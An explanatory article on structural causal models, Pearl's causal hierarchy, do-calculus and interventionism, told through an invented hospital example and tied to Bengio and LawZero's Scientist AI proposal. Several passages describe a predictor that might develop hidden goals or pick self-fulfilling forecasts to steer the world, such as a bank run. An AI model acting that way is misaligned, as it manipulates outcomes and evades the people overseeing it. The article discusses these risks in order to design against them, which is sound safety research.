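# Structural causal models and latent causes as the hypotheses of a Scientist AI

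## Causal models and the Scientist AI proposal

A causal model describes which things in some part of the world cause which others, precisely enough to calculate with. Epidemiologists use such models to work out whether a drug cures people or is just given to people who would have recovered anyway, and economists and geneticists use them for similar problems. In a structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did the most to develop, every variable has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and some randomness. Some of the variables may be latent, meaning they are in the model but not in the data.

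Since 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has been proposing a Scientist AI, a system that would explain what it observes and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing any goals. Its hypotheses would be causal models. Today's language models instead learn to continue text from the regularities in other text, and their training doesn't require an explicit account of what causes what. The case for Bengio's choice depends on two questions much older than AI: what a causal model offers that a good predictor lacks, and whether anyone can find the right causal model from data, which is already difficult with three variables.

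### A hospital with three variables

An invented hospital has 1,000 patients, all with the same disease. A random variable is a quantity whose value varies from case to case, with a probability for each value. This example uses three: S is 1 if the case is severe and 0 if it is mild, T is 1 if the doctors treat the patient, and R is 1 if the patient recovers.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
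| Severe cases | 200 of 400 recover (50%) | 40 of 100 recover (40%) |
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 320 of 400 recover (80%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 recover (58%) | 360 of 500 recover (72%) |

The conditional probability of recovery given treatment, P(R = 1 | T = 1), is the share of treated patients who recover, 58%. In general, P(A | B) is the probability that A and B both hold divided by the probability of B. Treated patients in this hospital recover less often than untreated ones, even though treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points among both severe and mild cases. This happens because the doctors give most of the treatment to severe cases, who are less likely to recover. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and recovery.

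Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds among cases that share the third variable's value. T and R would be conditionally independent given S if treated and untreated patients recovered equally often both among the severe cases and among the mild ones, but in this example they do not.

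A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. This hospital's graph has three: S → T, S → R and T → R. Since no route along the arrows leads back to where it began, it is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The variables with arrows into R, namely S and T, are R's parents. An SCM adds the equations:

- S = 1 if a < 0.5, otherwise 0
- T = 1 if b < 0.2 + 0.6 × S, otherwise 0
- R = 1 if c < 0.8 − 0.4 × S + 0.1 × T, otherwise 0

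The letters a, b and c stand for independent random numbers between 0 and 1. These are the noise, which represents everything about a patient that the model leaves out. For a severe case, the threshold in the second line is 0.8, so b falls below it and the patient gets the treatment four times in five. Each line is a mechanism, and an intervention replaces one line without changing the others. For example, if a ministry orders treatment for everybody, T = 1 replaces the second line.

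The graph gives the probability of any combination of values as the product P(S) × P(T | S) × P(R | S, T). For a patient with a severe case who gets treatment and recovers, this is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, which matches the 200 patients in the table.

If the hospital deletes the severity column from its files, S becomes a latent variable, but the SCM still describes how the other two columns came about. A different model, with no S and a single arrow from T to R under which treatment does harm, reproduces those two columns equally well.

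### What a graph implies about data

The missing arrows in a causal graph imply independences in the data. The hospital's graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies none. Removing each arrow in turn, while keeping the others, produces the three basic patterns.

Without the arrow T → R, treatment doesn't affect recovery, and the graph is the fork T ← S → R. Suppose 40% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones recover with or without treatment. Treated patients then recover 48% of the time and untreated ones 72%, because most treated patients are severe cases. Among severe cases, both rates are 40%. In a fork, the two effects are dependent, but they become independent once the common cause is known.

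Without S → R, the graph is a chain, S → T → R, in which severity affects recovery only through treatment. If 90% of treated and 50% of untreated patients recover, severe cases now do better than mild ones, 82% against 58%, because they are treated more often. Among treated patients, 90% recover whether their case is severe or mild. Knowing the middle variable of a chain makes the two ends independent, just as in the fork.

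If the doctors assign treatment by tossing a coin, the arrow S → T disappears and the graph becomes S → R ← T. R is now a collider, a variable at which two arrows meet. Severity and treatment are independent in the hospital as a whole, but they become dependent once R is known. With the original recovery rates and 250 patients in each of the four groups, 150 treated patients fail to recover, of whom 125 (83%) were severe cases. Of the 200 untreated patients who fail to recover, 150 (75%) were severe. Someone who stayed ill despite treatment was probably very ill to begin with. A researcher who studied only the patients still on the ward would therefore find a correlation between severity and treatment, even though neither affects the other and they share no cause.

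Pearl called the rule for deciding when a larger graph implies that two variables are independent d-separation. A path between two variables is closed if the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path is known, or if the path contains a collider and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is known. If every path is closed, the two variables are independent given what is known.

Under this rule, different graphs can imply the same independences. The chain S → T → R, the reversed chain R → T → S and the fork S ← T → R all make S and R independent given T, and imply no other independences. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio takes this as a reason for caution. Even infinite data from passive observation can be consistent with several causal models, and ordinary training tends to settle implicitly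 on one of them because the training objective doesn't require the others. If that model is wrong, the system can be confidently wrong about whether an action does harm. Bengio proposes that the AI keep a distribution over hypotheses instead.

### The 2025 design

Bengio first described the idea in *AI Scientists* as a pair of neural networks. One samples theories in proportion to their posterior probability given the data. The second learns to answer questions, with supervision only from the first. A theory would normally include latent variables that explain the individual observations.

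Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) turned this into a full proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The first part, the world model, generates causal theories made of logical statements. Each sample is a piece of a causal model that specifies which variables matter, what values they have, and which are direct causes of which. A theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior times its fit to the data, and the prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X.

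If the hospital's files did not record severity, the world model might sample one theory in which treatment harms patients and another in which unrecorded severity explains the figures. The inference machine should estimate whether treatment would harm the next patient by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability, because using only the best-fitting theory would hide the disagreement.

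A separate inference machine is necessary because people seldom ask for the probability of an effect given its direct causes. The SCM directly gives the probability of recovery given severity and treatment. Finding the probability that a treated patient who stayed ill was a severe case requires counting all the ways a treated patient can stay ill. In the table, 200 of 210 such patients were severe cases, or 95%. Bengio and colleagues give the example that it is easy to say how probable wet grass is if it rains, but much harder to say how probable rain is if the grass is wet, because snow, sleet and sprinklers can also wet the grass. The number of possible combinations of unstated values grows exponentially with the number of variables, so exact calculation is infeasible and a neural network has to approximate it.

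That network can learn from synthetic cases, which the world model can generate in any quantity. In the 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues emphasize that more computing power should therefore bring the answers closer to a single correct probability for each question, without more real data. They note an exception for questions that assume something of probability zero. Conditional probability is a ratio that is undefined in this case, so every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. They want to exclude such questions because a hidden goal could otherwise determine the answer. They suggest doing the sampling with generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects in proportion to a score. Researchers had already used these networks to sample causal models from a posterior, though only for short theories in narrow domains.

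### The 2026 design

In July 2026, LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025, published a second design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Every variable in this design is a statement in natural language, mathematics or code that is either true or false. One variable is "it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and another could be "this patient had a severe case". Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven results enter the data as facts. Everything else enters as a communication act, a record that a named source said something. A claim from the Flat Earth Society's website is recorded as the fact that the society made it, and the truth of the claim remains a latent variable.

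A causal model, W, covers all the statements at once. Because there are infinitely many statements, W has to be a program rather than a list of equations. Given a statement, the program returns a finite set of parent statements, a finite set of noise bits, and a mechanism that computes the statement's truth value from the two. (Several noise bits, read as a binary fraction, can serve as the random number b in the hospital example.) A parent cannot come later in time than its child. Every program gets some prior probability, with shorter ones favoured, and conditioning on the data gives a posterior over programs and so over statements. The construction assumes that at least one program is correct, and allows for several that no data could tell apart. For example, a program in which a mass in kilograms causes the mass in pounds fits any data exactly as well as one with the arrow reversed.

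All of this defines a target for the Predictor, the function that the developers would train. The Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with a language model, whose probabilities are about which words come next, not whether a sentence is true. The Predictor's training objective must have a single minimum, at the posterior. A second component, the Explainer, proposes a small set of latent statements relevant to a question, optionally with a chain or DAG that shows how to multiply their probabilities together. The Predictor, not the Explainer, supplies those probabilities.

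The Predictor can therefore answer in two ways. It can directly estimate that a treated patient has a 58% chance of recovery. Or the Explainer can propose the latent statement that the case is severe, and the system can average over it. If 80% of treated patients are severe cases, of whom 50% recover, and 20% are mild cases, of whom 90% recover, the average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. *Latent Coherence* (2026) identifies the agreement of the two routes with the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), where z runs over the values of the latent variable. If a system breaks this law, its answers depend on how the question is split up. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues expect the direct route to be fast but sometimes incoherent, and they want the averaging to correct it. During training, the Explainer's proposals also give the Predictor something to learn from about matters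 that no record states. When a source claims x, the proposals must include the statement that x is true.

In 2025, causal models were the output of a trained component, and the inference machine learned from them. In 2026, the posterior over whole causal models defines the correct answers, while the trained components handle single probabilities and small sets of latent statements, so neither the Predictor nor the Explainer ever has to write out a complete W. What the Predictor learns about causes may be stored in its weights and become explicit only to the extent that the Explainer's proposals express it. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls the two components the estimator and the generator, and describes the generator as extracting fragments of a causal model that were previously implicit in the estimator. A full causal world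 model remains a later goal.

In the new design, the Predictor must learn to answer questions about what would follow if the system released a given prediction. Bengio and colleagues write this as an intervention on that prediction, but the formal language of their 2026 paper does not include the do() notation, and they leave a rigorous treatment of it to later work. In practice, they suggest training the Predictor on examples that contain do(), such as those generated from sampled pieces of causal graphs.

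None of this is a finished system yet. The paper states requirements for the step that sorts text into facts and communication acts but gives no algorithm for it. According to Be Giant's promotional article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero will show its first working products in 2027. In the release that accompanied the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says the safety case rests on assumptions and covers one risk, that the Predictor develops hidden goals.

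### The reasons for causal hypotheses

Much of the design would work with any kind of hypothesis, because a posterior can range over theories that don't involve causes and a network can still average their predictions. Bengio and his co-authors give four main reasons for wanting causal hypotheses.

An ordinary probabilistic model describes the data as observed. In the *Cautious Scientist AI* essay, Bengio argues that a causal model also gives a new distribution for every intervention that sets its variables from outside, using the same parameters. The 2025 paper adds a use specific to safety. A forecast can cause the event it predicts, as when a predicted election result sways voters, so a system that could choose among self-fulfilling forecasts could steer the world. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask for the probability of an event supposing that nobody ever sees the answer. Fornasiere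 and colleagues would train the estimator only on questions of the form "how probable is Y if the output is q?", for various q, and they call answering such questions accurately an open problem.

Bengio also wants the prior to favour causal explanations because he expects them to hold up better when the data distribution changes, as it keeps doing through the actions of people, animals and other AIs. If the hospital's doctors began treating mild cases first, the correlation between treatment and recovery would shift, but the mechanism for recovery would stay the same. The 2026 design requires every future variable to share its mechanism with some past one, so that whatever the system has learned about the past carries over to its predictions.

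Access to latent causes matters most for honesty. Human text records what people chose to write, so a system that only predicts text learns what people would say. A system that treats a claim's truth as one possible cause of the text, alongside the writer's intentions, can estimate that truth separately. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect factual causes to dominate the posterior once there is enough data, because a single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain statements by many authors in many places. A model without that fact must explain each statement separately. They present this expectation as an assumption that any real implementation should test.

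The last reason is that causal models are compact. Assigning a probability to every combination of 20 yes-or-no variables takes 1,048,575 numbers, but 160 are enough if each variable has at most three direct causes. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to favour many small mechanisms with few variables each. They expect such theories to be easier for people to read and to require less data. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, and although playing well takes a large neural network, that network can learn from games generated by the rules. By the same reasoning, a Scientist AI would need only enough real-world evidence to identify the world's rules, and could then use computing power to learn from data generated by those rules.

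The Scientist AI proposal also bases a safety argument on compactness. A theory of the world that included an agent with its own plans would need extra bits to describe that agent. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

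## Questions a causal model can answer and a predictor cannot

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Observational questions are about the world as it runs by itself, such as how often treated patients recovered. The hospital's records answer these directly, and the answers are ordinary conditional probabilities such as P(R = 1 | T = 1). The records do not directly answer questions at the other two levels. Interventional questions are about what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, such as what share of patients would recover if the hospital treated everyone, written P(R = 1 | do(T = 1)). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a case with a known outcome had something been different, such as whether a particular patient who stayed ill without treatment would have recovered with it.

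A complete SCM can answer all of these questions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the levels by how the equations are used. An observational probability comes from drawing the noise many times, running the equations and counting how often the event happens. An interventional probability comes from doing the same after replacing an equation. A counterfactual comes from running two or more versions of the equations on the same draw of the noise and comparing the results. A system that has learned just the distribution of past records can compute only the observational probabilities, because it has no equations to replace.

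### From records to the effect of a policy

In a variant of the hospital example, untreated severe cases recover 30% of the time instead of 40%, and the other figures stay the same. Treatment now raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points for severe cases and 10 for mild ones. Half the patients are still severe cases, and the doctors still treat 80% of them and 20% of the mild cases.

| | Share severe | Share mild | Recovery rate |
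|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors treated | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 |
| Patients the doctors left untreated | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70 |
| Everyone, if all got treatment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 |
| Everyone, if nobody did | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55 |

A predictor trained on the records would correctly predict worse outcomes for treated patients than for untreated ones. A manager who ended the treatment for that reason would lower the recovery rate to 55%.

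The calculation in the lower half of the table starts from the graph's product, P(S) × P(T | S) × P(R | S, T). An order to treat everybody removes the middle factor and leaves the other two as they were. Summing what remains over the values of S gives the adjustment formula:

P(R | do(T = t)) = Σ P(R | T = t, S = s) × P(S = s)

Ordinary conditioning gives almost the same expression:

P(R | T = t) = Σ P(R | T = t, S = s) × P(S = s | T = t)

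Conditioning and adjustment differ only in how they weight severe and mild cases. Conditioning uses the mix among the patients who got treatment, while adjustment uses the mix in the whole hospital. Every term in the adjustment formula comes from existing records, so the hospital can evaluate a policy it has never tried, provided that the severe and mild groups each contain both treated and untreated patients.

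Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) prove in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* that, in any causal graph without loops, adjusting for all the direct causes of a variable is enough to estimate the effect of setting it. Adjusting for more variables can make the estimate worse. They give the example of aspirin, which relieves headaches by lowering prostaglandin levels. An analyst who compared only people with equal prostaglandin levels after the dose would remove most of aspirin's effect from the estimate.

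If the severity column is missing, the hospital can't use the formula. Of every 100 patients, the doctors treated 50, of whom 29 recovered. The other 50 might all have recovered under treatment, or none of them might have, so between 29% and 79% of patients would recover if everyone were treated. Of the 50 untreated patients, 35 recovered, so by the same reasoning between 35% and 85% would recover if no one were treated. The treatment and recovery columns are therefore compatible with a treatment that raises the recovery rate by 44 points and with one that lowers it by 56.

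Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(), the symbol for an action. The first adds or drops an observation, the second exchanges an action for an observation, and the third adds or drops an action. Each rule applies only if certain variables are d-separated in a version of the graph with some arrows removed. The goal is an expression that contains no do() and mentions only variables in the data. If the rules can produce one, the effect is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value.

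Suppose the hospital has no record of severity but has measured whether the drug reached an effective level in each patient's blood, M. Suppose also that the drug works only through this level, and that severity affects the level only by influencing who gets the drug. Nothing then confounds treatment and blood level, so P(M | do(T = t)) is just P(M | T = t). Severity does confound blood level and recovery, but only by way of treatment, so adjusting for treatment removes the problem. Putting the two steps together gives

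P(R | do(T = t)) = Σ P(m | t) × [Σ P(R | m, t′) × P(t′)]

where the outer sum is over blood levels m and the inner one over treatments t′. The hospital can calculate the effect without ever learning who was severely ill, though the answer is only as good as the two suppositions about the drug.

If no sequence of do-calculus rules removes every do(), the graph and the observational data do not determine the effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that every result of the do-calculus also follows from ordinary probability theory and the definition of an intervention. The do-calculus adds a systematic method that is guaranteed to find a formula whenever one exists.

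### What would have happened to one patient

A patient got no treatment and stayed ill. To find the probability that treatment would have cured this patient, one needs the equation for recovery, which with the new figures is

R = 1 if c < 0.8 − 0.5 × S + 0.1 × T + 0.1 × S × T, otherwise 0

The calculation has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. Abduction uses what happened to update the probabilities of the noise and of anything else unknown. Of 1,000 patients, 150 stay ill without treatment, 70 of them severe cases and 80 mild. The noise c must be above 0.3 for the severe cases and above 0.8 for the mild ones, since otherwise they would have recovered.
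2. Action replaces the equation for treatment with T = 1.
3. Prediction runs the equations with the updated noise. Severe cases now recover if c is below 0.5, which is true of 20 of the 70. Mild cases recover if c is below 0.9, which is true of 40 of the 80.

Treatment would have cured 60 of the 150, so the answer is 40%.

Such answers can reverse a conclusion drawn at the level below. In an example by Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and the doctors prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant people have. Of the untreated patients, the drug would have saved only about 2% of those who died and killed about 89% of those who survived. The doctors were therefore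 choosing well, although a trial that compared treating everyone with treating no one would have found that the drug lowers survival.

The 40% in the hospital example depends on an assumption that no experiment can check. The equation uses a single number, c, to determine whether a patient recovers both with and without treatment, so anyone who would recover untreated would also recover treated. If two independent numbers determined the two outcomes instead, every recovery rate in every experiment would stay the same, but the answer would rise to 71%. The patient's illness without treatment would then give no information about the outcome with treatment, apart from what it reveals about severity. Other equations with the same graph and the same experimental results give answers from 40% to 87%.

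A simple example of the problem uses two independent fair coins, T for the treatment and U for a hidden fact about the patient. Recovery is Y = U in one SCM and Y = T XOR U in the other, where T XOR U is 1 if exactly one of T and U is 1.

| Hidden coin | Y = U, untreated / treated | Y = T XOR U, untreated / treated |
|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | ill / ill | ill / recovers |
| U = 1 | recovers / recovers | recovers / ill |

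In both models, half of treated patients recover, and so do half of untreated patients. Setting either T or Y leaves the other equally likely to take either value, so the models agree on all passive observations and on every experiment with these two variables. But they disagree about whether a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without treatment. In the first model, treatment affects nobody, so the patient certainly would have. In the second, treatment cures half of all patients and harms the other half, so a treated patient who recovered certainly wouldn't have recovered without it.

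### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved that such gaps between the levels are the normal case. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers SCMs without loops over a finite set of observed variables, each with finitely many values. A level collapses to a lower one, relative to a given SCM, if every SCM that matches it on all lower-level statements also matches it on all higher-level statements. To measure how common collapse is, Bareinboim and colleagues treat SCMs with identical counterfactual probabilities as one point, which turns the set of all SCMs into a region of a finite-dimensional space. The theorem is that the points where any collapse occurs have Lebesgue measure zero in this region.

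Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume. The levels stay distinct for almost all SCMs, and the exceptions take up no more of the region than a line takes up of a square. For example, if X is a fair coin and Y always copies it, experiments settle every counterfactual. Real mechanisms need not resemble random draws from a smooth distribution, and a lamp that always follows its switch is an exception of this kind.

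The qualifier "almost all" is needed only for the step from intervention to counterfactual. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, because whatever the true SCM is, another one fits the same observational data perfectly but predicts a different effect for some intervention. For example, when the variables depend on each other, a single hidden cause that sets them all can explain the whole pattern, and changing one variable would then have no effect on the others.

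The theorem rules out learning everything at a higher level from lower-level data without further assumptions, but we can still learn something. From the hospital's two columns alone, we can tell that the effect of treating everyone is between 29% and 79%, and adding the severity column and the graph gives the exact value. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a proof that causal inference is impossible.

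Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, ask whether data could confirm the assumptions that would close the gap. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of statistical tests converges on it when it is true and keeps the rate of false acceptance bounded when it is false. No hypothesis that would allow arbitrary counterfactuals to be inferred from experiments is verifiable in this sense, even if the researcher can run every conceivable experiment without limit. Likewise, reading about more trials would never change the relative odds that a Scientist AI's prior gave to the two coin models. A prior that favours short programs would probably favour Y = U, but only because the equation is simpler.

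A large enough neural network can approximate any function, including the true causal mechanisms, but it may not learn those mechanisms however much data it is trained on. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia et al., 2021) defines neural causal models, which are SCMs with neural networks as mechanisms, and proves that the hierarchy theorem holds for them, so a network that could represent the true mechanisms can fit the data perfectly with the wrong ones.

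They then supply the missing information as a causal graph that the network must satisfy. Their algorithm trains two copies of the network to fit the same data, pushing one towards the highest value of the effect in question and the other towards the lowest. If the two values match, the effect is identifiable and the algorithm returns it. For the hospital's two columns, with a graph that allows a hidden common cause, the copies would ideally reach 79% and 29%, so the algorithm would return no answer.

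### Whether ordinary probability is enough

Some statisticians doubt that causal reasoning needs its own language. In a review, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), Andrew Gelman wrote that he did not think the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. Mlodozeniec and colleagues work out an alternative. They advise writing down one joint probability distribution over all the situations of interest, including the imagined ones, and then conditioning on the data as usual.

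In the hospital example, this means adding a second set of variables, S\*, T\* and R\*, for a world in which everyone gets treatment. Severity has the same distribution in both worlds, and recovery depends on severity and treatment in the same way, but T\* is 1 whatever the value of S\*. Ordinary conditioning on the records then gives a 70% probability that R\* = 1, without using do(). Counterfactuals work similarly, except that the two worlds also share facts about the individual patient.

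The method is sound, and it refutes Pearl's claim that nobody can answer causal questions in statistical vocabulary, at least if "statistical" covers all of probability theory. Mlodozeniec and colleagues think the dispute is mostly about the word "statistical", which Pearl uses for the study of a single, unchanging distribution. A causal model therefore has an advantage over a predictor of the recorded population, but not over probability theory in general.

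The modeller must still make all the causal assumptions, including that recovery works the same way in both worlds, that treatment does not, and that no other common cause is missing. If patients with a fever take more aspirin and also have a type of headache that responds less to it, a joint model without fever will give a wrong answer, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress. For counterfactuals, the modeller must also choose which noise the two worlds share. They would share a patient's constitution, but perhaps not the random variation in how much active ingredient a tablet contains. Under the standard definition for SCMs, they share all the noise.

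They also note, correctly, that a Bayesian can calculate a posterior for an effect that is not identifiable. But some uncertainty will remain no matter how much data is collected, and how the posterior spreads probability over the remaining possible values will depend on the prior. The joint-distribution method therefore does not contradict the hierarchy theorem.

An SCM is still convenient because replacing mechanisms is a general rule for moving from the observed world to any altered one. Without such a rule, the modeller has to describe each altered world separately. This is manageable for one question about aspirin, but not for a system that must answer questions nobody listed in advance. The two approaches are compatible, and the 2026 Scientist AI design draws on both. Its hypotheses are SCMs, but Bengio and colleagues observe that one can in principle treat an intervention as conditioning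 on an additional variable that represents how the outcome would respond.

### Forecasts as interventions

The Scientist AI's own forecasts are the interventions that matter most to its safety case. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the Predictor's estimate, Q, from the number the system releases, Q̃, which they include as a variable in the causal model. Questions about the effects of releasing a number then take the form "how probable is y, given x and do(Q̃ = q)?"

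The do() matters here for the same reason as in the hospital. If a well-informed forecaster publishes a 90% chance of a run on a bank, readers learn something about the state of the bank and also become more likely to withdraw their money. To work out what releasing the number would cause, we have to leave out what it reveals about the bank, because releasing it doesn't change how sound the bank already was. The 2026 design therefore requires that intervening on a forecast change only the probabilities of future events.

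Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.1 + 0.8q when the system releases the forecast q. A forecast of 10% would make the chance 18%, and a forecast of 90% would make it 82%, so both would be wrong once published. The forecast that remains correct satisfies q = 0.1 + 0.8q, which gives q = 0.5. Bengio and colleagues call this condition performative prediction consistency.

There may be more than one such forecast. If depositors ignore warnings up to 50% and panic at anything higher, so that the chance of a run jumps from 10% to 90%, then forecasts of 10% and 90% are both self-consistent. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, although one of them ruins the bank. If instead the government rescues any bank with a forecast above 50%, and the chance falls from 90% to 10% at that point, no forecast is self-consistent. (This requires a jump: if the chance varies continuously with the forecast,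 at least one consistent value always exists.)

The design leaves this choice to the scaffold, the surrounding code that decides what to release. The Predictor only estimates what would follow for each possible q. The scaffold then chooses among the consistent forecasts by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the safer one. If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest, or release nothing. During training, the data are fixed and the Predictor receives no signal about the effects of released forecasts, so the posterior it should learn is well defined even when the choice of what to release is not.

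All of this requires the Predictor to correctly model how people respond to forecasts, which takes interventional knowledge. By the hierarchy theorem, it cannot get that knowledge from passive records without further assumptions. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which a forecast can influence its own outcome, and adding the results to the dataset. These would be real experiments, but applying their results to a bank run also requires assuming that depositors respond to forecasts by a mechanism already present in the data.

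## What an intervention is, and objections to defining causes by it

Intervening in an SCM means replacing one of its equations. This changes the model, but doesn't specify what someone would have to do to real patients or depositors for the model's prediction to apply to them. The philosopher James Woodward gave an influential account of this in *Making Things Happen* (2003). His theory, interventionism, holds that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. Most of the theory's content is in the conditions a change to X must meet to count as an intervention.

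### The barometer and the storm

Falling air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings storms. The needle drops before the storms but does not cause them, and theories of causation differ in how they explain this.

On a simple regularity theory, one thing causes another if the second always follows the first, so a reliable enough barometer would cause storms. Probabilistic theories require a cause to raise the probability of its effect even among cases that agree on earlier factors. They rule out the barometer as a cause if air pressure is one of those factors, because on days with equal pressure the needle gives no further information about the weather. Process theories require an unbroken physical process that carries energy or momentum from cause to effect. They rule out the barometer because no such process runs from the needle to the storm, but they also rule out every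 omission, such as a gardener's failure to water a plant that then dies.

Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed an agency theory in 1993, on which A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Pushing a barometer's needle down would not bring about a storm, so the needle does not count as a cause. But as Woodward notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an experimenter could freely choose to check the air pressure first and set the needle to match. The needle would then still predict storms, even though the experimenter had set it freely.

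Woodward's own definition does not mention agents. As quoted by Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, it requires an intervention variable I, for X with respect to Y, to meet four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. At some values of I, X depends only on I and no longer on its usual causes.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a path that does not go through X.

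A coin toss that decides where someone fixes the needle meets all four conditions. The experimenter who checks the pressure violates the fourth. A doctor who hands out a useless pill violates the third if patients recover because they expect to. A magnet that nudges the needle while the pressure still moves it violates the second, although experimenters can learn a lot from such "soft" interventions. The conditions don't require a person to intervene, so a beetle that jams the needle could also qualify.

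### Direct, total and contributing causes

Suppose each hour of exercise burns 400 calories and also makes people hungry enough to eat 400 more. However much they exercise, their energy balance (calories eaten minus calories burned) stays the same. Exercise is not a total cause of energy balance, because no intervention on exercise changes the balance when everything else is free to respond. It is still a direct cause, because if a second intervention held food intake fixed, each extra hour of exercise would lower the balance by 400 calories.

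Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If calories burned is added as a variable, exercise affects the balance only through burning and eating, so it is no longer a direct cause. It is instead a contributing cause along each of the two paths, which means that every link in the path is a direct causal relation and that some intervention on exercise changes the balance while the variables off the path stay fixed. Woodward later suggested removing the dependence on the list of variables by saying that X causes Y, without qualification, if it is a direct or contributing cause relative to at least one list.

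### Modularity

Modularity is the claim that one mechanism can change while the others stay as they are. The following two equations, with noise terms U and V, illustrate why SCMs need it:

- Y = 2X + U
- Z = X + 3Y + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. Replacing the second equation with this one gives a new model that fits every record of X, Y and Z exactly as well. But if someone raises Y by 1 from outside, Z rises by 3 in the original model and stays the same in the new one, where Y does not appear in the equation for Z. (The new model's noise terms, U and W, are correlated, as they would be if Y and Z had a hidden common cause.) The two models are algebraically equivalent, and become different causal hypotheses only when we add the assumption of modularity, that each equation would still hold if the others were changed. The adjustment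 formula also relies on this assumption. Lange and Kording (2025) point out in *Causality in the human niche* that there is no do-calculus without it.

In *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), the statistician Philip Dawid warned against reading such claims off a graph. A DAG that fits the records may have Markov equivalents with different arrows. Dawid would add a variable for the regime, which indicates whether the doctors chose the treatment or somebody set it from outside. The modeller then has to state explicitly that recovery has the same probability in both regimes, given treatment and severity. A trial could refute that statement, but records alone cannot settle it, so Dawid's warning matters for a Scientist AI under any definition of "cause".

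### Circularity

Interventionism is circular, because it defines causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. Woodward accepts that it therefore cannot reduce causation to anything else, but denies that the circle is vicious. Suppose we test whether a drug cures patients by tossing a coin to decide who gets it. We need to know that the coin decides who gets the drug and can affect recovery only through the drug, but we don't need to know already whether the drug works.

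Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, ask how anyone knows that the coin causes treatment. By Woodward's definition, it does so only if intervening on the coin with a second variable would change who gets treated. Showing that the second variable is an intervention requires a third, and so on without end. People do know that coin tosses work as interventions, so they must have some causal knowledge from another source, such as correlations combined with the order of events in time.

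The circular definitions are not a problem for an SCM, because it takes mechanisms as given and defines interventions in terms of them. The regress is a problem about evidence, and scientists have faced it. Louis Pasteur and Félix Pouchet disagreed about whether life could arise spontaneously in air that experimenters had heated, filtered through cotton or passed through sulphuric acid. Pasteur's side held that these treatments removed only living things, while believers in spontaneous generation could reply that they also destroyed some vital component of the air. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the treatment was an intervention. A Scientist AI that reads about an experiment faces the same problem, because "the researchers changed only X" is a causal hypothesis that may be false.

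### Causes that nobody can manipulate

The Moon causes the tides, but nobody can move the Moon. Even a passing star that shifted its orbit would not be a proper intervention, because the star's gravity would also pull on the oceans, which violates the third condition. Woodward replies that we can calculate from Newton's theory how the tides would differ if the Moon's pull alone were different, and that this is enough for the causal claim. The problem does not arise in Pearl's framework, where one sets the variable and recalculates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* describes a similar proposal by Alexander Reutlinger, who argues that setting variables by imaginary miracles can do everything Woodward's conditions do. All three approaches give the same predictions about tides.

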